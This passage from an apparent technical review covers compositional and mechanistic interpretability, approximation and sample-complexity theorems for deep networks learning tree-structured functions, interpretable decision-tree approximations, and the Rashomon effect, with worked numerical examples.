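Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (May 2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose to rearrange the network before interpreting it. They look for a new diagram that computes the same function, exactly or within a chosen tolerance, but has a shorter description. They call this compressive refinement. The length of an explanation has three parts:

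length = wiring + contents of the boxes + interpretation of the boxes.

For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If it contains two groups of 50 inputs and 50 outputs that never affect each other, two smaller boxes with 2,500 weights each can replace it. The new diagram has slightly more wiring but half as many weights, and it shows that the groups are independent.

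A shorter description can still be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a rearrangement as an improvement only if it shortens the description of the wiring and contents by at least as much as it adds to the difficulty of interpretation. People have to judge that difficulty, so to avoid asking them each time, Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to understand, such as sparse connections.

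They prove that a shorter description always means a better explanation, provided that the code ranks models by how hard people find them to interpret. This condition assumes much of what a user would want to know. They also discuss the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of a capable system, although their theorems do not need it. If the conjecture is false for some network, the search should fail to find a simpler arrangement. The proposal is still theoretical, and an efficient automatic search has yet to be developed.

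### Large language models

No known composed model has abilities close to those of a large language model. Zhan and Kang's method needs experts to name suitable base functions, and no expert can list the functions that turn several pages of text into a good continuation. Tull and colleagues favour language models whose parts are connected according to grammar, but the examples they analyse are only a few sentences long. Rudin's remedy is therefore unavailable for large language models, and anyone who wants to understand one has to study the trained network. Günther and colleagues' theorems cover only tabular data, so they do not settle how much such study can reveal.

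Researchers call this kind of study mechanistic interpretability. Gauderis and colleagues describe it as breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does and then testing the proposals. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it examines the network's computation between input and output. Early work often treated single neurons as the parts, while researchers using newer methods look for better ones, sometimes ignoring the network's original layout. If the parts are badly chosen, a correct description of each one can still fail to explain how the whole network behaves.

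## What is proved about approximation and sample size

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody knew the true function, so it was hard to tell how much the hierarchy helped. Mathematicians avoid this problem by assuming the true function has a certain structure and working out how large a model and how many observations it takes to learn it. They have done this mainly for deep networks, and their results weaken one argument for building a hierarchy by hand.

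### A tree with eight inputs

Imagine a health score that depends on eight measurements, but only through pairs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

For example, h₁ could compute body mass index from weight and height, and h₂ could compute the difference between the two blood pressure readings. h₅ and h₆ each combine two of the four results from h₁ to h₄, and h₇ combines the results of h₅ and h₆. The score has eight inputs, but each of its seven functions has only two.

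Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, use a function of this shape as their main example. They compare a shallow network, which has one hidden layer, with a deep network that has a group of units for each of the seven functions and connects the groups as in the formula. Let m be the number of derivatives that the functions have, with a limit on the size of those derivatives. To stay within ε of the true function everywhere, the networks need the following numbers of units, up to constant factors:

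- Shallow network: ε^(−8/m)
- Deep network: 7 × ε^(−2/m)

With m = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 units for the shallow network and 70 for the deep one. With ε = 0.01, it is 100 million for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one. Each unit in the shallow network also has ten parameters, compared with four in the deep network, because it receives all eight inputs.

A grid shows where the exponents come from. A function with two derivatives is nearly straight over short distances, and a straight approximation over a distance w has an error of about w². For an error of 0.1, w must be about 0.32, so covering a length of 1 takes about 3.16 cells of width w. A function of two inputs then takes about 3.16² = 10 cells, and a function of eight inputs takes about 3.16⁸ = 10,000. The number of units in a network grows in the same way, although the units don't correspond to cells.

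Errors also accumulate from one level of the deep network to the next. Suppose each group of units approximates its function to within ε. The group for h₅ then receives inputs that are off by up to ε. Under the theorem's limit on slopes, these errors change its output by at most ε, and the group's own error adds up to another ε. After three levels the error is at most 3ε, so keeping it below 0.1 takes about 210 units instead of 70. If the functions were steeper and each could double the errors in its inputs, the final error could reach 7ε.

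For smooth functions of eight inputs in general, no reasonable method can improve on the shallow network's ε^(−8/m). Tree-shaped functions are a special case, and a shallow network can compute some of them with few units. For example, it can add up all eight inputs with two ReLU units. But Poggio and colleagues cite examples of composed functions for which a shallow network provably needs exponentially many units.

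The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. For ReLU, Poggio and colleagues give a version that assumes only a limit on the slope of the functions. If that limit is 1 and ε is 0.1, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700.

The deep network's connections must include those of the tree. If the tree combines weight with height but the network can combine weight only with blood pressure, the theorem does not apply. Extra connections do not worsen the approximation, so a network with every possible connection covers every way of pairing the inputs, but it has more parameters.

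Hierarchies of other shapes follow the same rule. A function with d inputs needs about ε^(−d/m) units, and the total is the sum over all functions. If a single function of four inputs replaced h₅, h₆ and h₇, it would need 100 units, and the whole network would need 140. The function with the most inputs relative to its smoothness usually accounts for most of the total.

A second level can reduce the number of parameters needed even for a function of two inputs. Because |x² − y²| has a kink, approximating it to within ε as a general function of two inputs takes about ε^(−2) parameters. Treating it as a polynomial followed by |t| takes about ε^(−1). For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 parameters instead of 10,000. A hand-built model with squares and |t| in its candidate sets could represent the function exactly.

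### From units to observations

More units lower the approximation error, but the data then have to determine more parameters. In the classical analysis, which Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, these two effects determine the best size of network. If it has M parameters, N observations to learn from, and no function in the true hierarchy has more than K inputs, its expected squared error is about

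M^(−2m/K) + M/N.

The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the estimation error. The best M makes them roughly equal, which gives an error of about N^(−2m/(2m+K)). The table shows this error for m = 2 and N = 1,000, ignoring constants.

| True function | K | Best number of parameters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function of eight inputs | 8 | N^(2/3) = 100 | N^(−1/3) = 0.1 |
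| Tree of two-input functions | 2 | N^(1/3) = 10 | N^(−2/3) = 0.01 |

Without the tree structure, it would take a million observations to reach an error of 0.01.

*On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates* (Kohler and Langer, 2020) proves this rate, up to a power of log N, for fully connected ReLU networks. The true function is assumed to be a hierarchical composition model. A model of level 0 is a single input, and a model of each higher level applies a smooth function to up to K models of the level below. The eight-variable tree has level 3. The functions may differ in smoothness and number of inputs, and the one whose combination of the two gives the slowest rate determines the overall rate.

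Earlier proofs needed networks in which most weights were zero, and at least one did not specify which weights. Kohler and Langer show that the zero weights are unnecessary. Their network can be set up without knowing which inputs belong together or how many levels there are, but its right size still depends on m and K. In one version of the theorem, the number of layers grows like log N and the width like N^(K/(4m+2K)). Since m and K are usually unknown, Kohler and Langer suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

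The full bound multiplies the rate by (log N)⁶, which is about 109,000 for N = 1,000. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound for the tree would not fall below 1 until about 25 trillion observations. The theorem therefore describes how fast the error eventually falls. The values 0.01 and 0.1 in the table compare two rates and do not predict the error of a real network.

### More parameters than observations

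Many modern networks have more parameters (M) than observations (N), so the classical analysis gives no useful limit on the estimation error. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. They compute a size for each layer, much like the one in the bound for choice models, and multiply these sizes together. The estimation error is at most proportional to this product divided by √N, however wide the network is. They also prove that wide networks whose product of layer sizes is limited can approximate composed functions.

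For a tree of two-input functions with m = 2 and L levels, the bound on the squared error falls like N^(−1/(4L+2)). Eight inputs give three levels, so the rate is N^(−1/14), which is 0.61 at N = 1,000. Without the tree structure, the rate is N^(−2/49), or 0.75. The tree structure matters more as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 inputs, the rate is N^(−1/42) with the tree and about N^(−1/6,400) without it.

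These rates are far slower than the classical ones. Ignoring constants, the new bound requires 10¹⁴ observations to reach an error of 0.1 for the eight-variable tree, while the old one requires about 32. Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether either part of their analysis is tight, so the slow rate may come from the proof rather than the networks. In the simulated travel choices, a network with about 50,000 weights came close to the minimum loss with 10,000 observations.

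Huang and colleagues expect their results to apply widely, because any function that a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of functions with few inputs. But such a composition can have many levels. With 1,000 levels, the exponent in the guarantee would be about 1/4,000, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic dataset.

### When a small biased model loses

If the true function is a hierarchy of simple functions, both a hand-built model and a suitable deep network can benefit from that structure, so composition alone does not make the hand-built model's error fall faster as the sample grows. The theorems therefore do not support the common claim that a hand-built model needs less data because it is composed of simple parts.

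The hand-built model has a fixed number of parameters, r. With noise of variance 1, its estimation error is about r/N, which falls faster than the network's N^(−2/3). The network has to grow with the data to keep lowering its approximation error. But the hand-built model may have an approximation error b, its bias, that more data does not reduce.

Suppose the hand-built model has 14 parameters, two for each function in the tree, so its error is b + 14/N. Suppose also that the network's error is 10 × N^(−2/3) if it benefits from the tree structure, and 10 × N^(−1/3) if it doesn't, either because the true function lacks that structure or because training fails to find it. The factor of 10 is only a guess, since the theorems give no usable constant. The table shows the number of observations at which the network's error falls below the hand-built model's.

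| Bias of the hand-built model | Network benefits from the tree | Network doesn't benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 780 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Raising the network's constant from 10 to 20 would make the numbers in the middle column almost three times as large and those in the last column eight times as large. For comparison, approximating x³ with a straight line between −1 and 1 caused a bias of 0.023.

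This pattern appeared in real data from the travel survey. The linear logit model performed better at about 1,000 trips, and the network performed better above 10,000.

Better base functions that cut the bias to a tenth would therefore keep the small model ahead of the network for more than thirty times as many observations, and with no bias it would stay ahead indefinitely. Adding base functions as the data grow would also lower the bias, but the number of parameters would no longer be fixed, and the model would face the same trade-off as the network.

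### Finding the weights

All these theorems concern networks with the right weights, and they don't prove that training finds those weights. Poggio and colleagues treat training as a separate question. Kohler and Langer's theorem applies to a network whose squared error on the data is the smallest possible or very close to it. They include a few lines of code for fitting such a network with Adam, a form of gradient descent, but don't prove that Adam finds one.

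Gradient descent may fail to learn a function that fits the tree perfectly. Suppose each of the eight inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is the product of all eight. This function fits the tree, with multiplication at all seven places. But x₁x₂ on its own gives no information about the outcome, and neither does any other product of fewer than eight inputs. A network that has learned some of the pairs predicts no better than before, so gradient descent has little to guide it until the network has learned almost all of the multiplications.

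Other hierarchies are easier to learn because each term helps a network find the next. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, a network can learn x₁ by itself, which makes x₁x₂ easier to find, and so on. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that gradient methods can efficiently learn such "staircase" functions and functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs.

Knowing the hierarchy can therefore help with training even though it doesn't improve the rate. If h₁ is the body mass index, a builder can write down its formula and fit only the other functions. A builder who can measure an intermediate variable can separately fit the function that produces it. In the product example, measurements of x₁x₂ would turn one hard problem into several easy ones. Hand-built models can still fail in training, as one of Zhan and Kang's clinical-trial formulas did when they added a constant.

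The right connections seem to help ordinary networks too. When Poggio and colleagues trained several networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, those in which each unit took input from a small patch of the image clearly beat the fully connected ones, even when the patches did not share weights. The fully connected networks did not do worse for lack of weights, because the first layer alone of each had about 1.6 million, more than either patch-based network had in total.

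### What a small tree of simple questions can do

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a readable model can approximate a given classifier at all, which is a different problem from how fast a network learns. It uses decision trees to approximate classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. Each node of a tree contains a question from a fixed set, which plays the role of a candidate set. The complexity of a tree is its depth, the largest number of questions used to classify any case.

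They prove that if the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities:

- For some distribution of cases, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- A fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

A decision tree cannot correctly classify every point in the plane as inside or outside a disk if its tests can only check whether a point is to the left of some vertical line. Two points on the same vertical line, one inside the disk and one outside, get the same result on every such test, so adding more tests of this kind doesn't help.

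If the tree can split along lines in any direction, it can approximate the disk as closely as desired. But if most points lie very close to the circle, the tree needs many lines, and the number grows without limit as the points get closer.

Now suppose the disk has radius 1 and no points lie between radius 1 and 1.1. The boundary of a regular octagon fits in this gap, so eight questions classify every point correctly. If the gap ends at radius 1.01, the tree needs 23 questions. The number depends on the width of the gap, not on where the points lie or how accurate the tree has to be.

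Surprisingly, there is no intermediate case, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the accuracy improves. The proof first assumes that, for some depth d and every distribution, there is a tree of depth d that does slightly better than guessing, with an error of at most 1/2 − γ. A theorem from game theory then shows that, for any finite set of cases, some weighted mixture of these trees has a majority vote that is right in every case. A limited number of trees from the mixture is enough to preserve that majority. Bressan and colleagues combine them into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. The depth of the combined tree does not depend on the accuracy. If no such d exists, they construct a distribution for which no limit on the depth works.

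In this theory, a tree counts as "interpretable" if its depth has a limit, even if a person couldn't read it. A related theorem, which also covers sets of questions with an infinite VC dimension, limits the depth to d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2ε)). For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and an error ε of 1%, the limit is 587 questions. The depth actually needed may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Different distributions may need different trees, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find them and how much data that takes.

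The first two cases are useful warnings for someone building a composed classifier. In the first, the candidate set lacks something essential, and adding layers cannot make up for it. In the second, a small model may work on current inputs but fail when more inputs lie near the boundary.

### When many models are equally good

Many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this observation after *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

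One argument is that if a class contains many accurate models, at least one of them is probably simple. In its first version, the simple models are a random selection from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is accurate, 526 simple models give at least a 99% probability that the best of them comes close to the best model in the whole class. If only 0.1% is accurate, it takes 5,156.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random. Real simple models also tend to share the same weaknesses. For example, having thousands of straight lines to choose from does not help fit a curve, because none of them bends.

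Their second version replaces random selection with two conditions. Every accurate complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its error. The best complex model then has a simple neighbour that is almost as accurate. This follows from the two conditions alone, however large the Rashomon set is. A large set shows that there are many accurate simple models, but the existence of even one depends on the assumption that simple models can approximate complex ones with small error.

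Semenova and colleagues say most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is generally intractable, and studies only the good models that particular training runs produce. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check. If several standard methods are about equally accurate on a dataset, its Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

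By this test, the pneumonia data were promising, since logistic regression, random forests and additive models were almost equally accurate. On the bike rental data, XGBoost's typical error was less than half that of an additive model with one curve per variable, so those data were not promising.

Noise is one reason many models can be equally good. Suppose two models are wrong in 10% and 15% of cases, and someone then flips a fifth of the labels at random. Their error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, and more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that random flips also make a model's error vary more from case to case. Complex models then tend to overfit, and an analyst who checks them on held-out data will choose a simpler class. In tests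 on real data, the best depth of a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.

They also find, in 19 datasets, that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. This alone doesn't show that simple models are as accurate as complex ones, because the ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class. Comparing accuracy across classes requires held-out data, and the result depends on the sample size. In the calculation of crossing points, doubling the noise variance doubles the number of observations at which the network overtakes the small model. More noise therefore extends the range of sample sizes in which the small model is the better choice, but it does not remove that model's bias.

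Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that for simple models to match complex ones, the data must be noisy enough and simple functions must be able to represent the complex ones well enough. Rudin believes that most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes meet these conditions. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and the readable model let power engineers point out problems in the data. Rudin does not expect the same for images and language, where the correct label is rarely in doubt and large networks do best.

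A short formula can match a large network even when the target has no noise. Zhan and Kang's formula did so for Fisher's exact test because response rates were the right inputs and a straight boundary was nearly the right shape.

The Rashomon effect also makes a readable model harder to trust as a description of the world. Breiman worried that two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and draw opposite conclusions about how nature works. Rudin therefore recommends readable models for prediction, but to find out which variables matter or what causes what, she prefers methods that don't rely on a single model.
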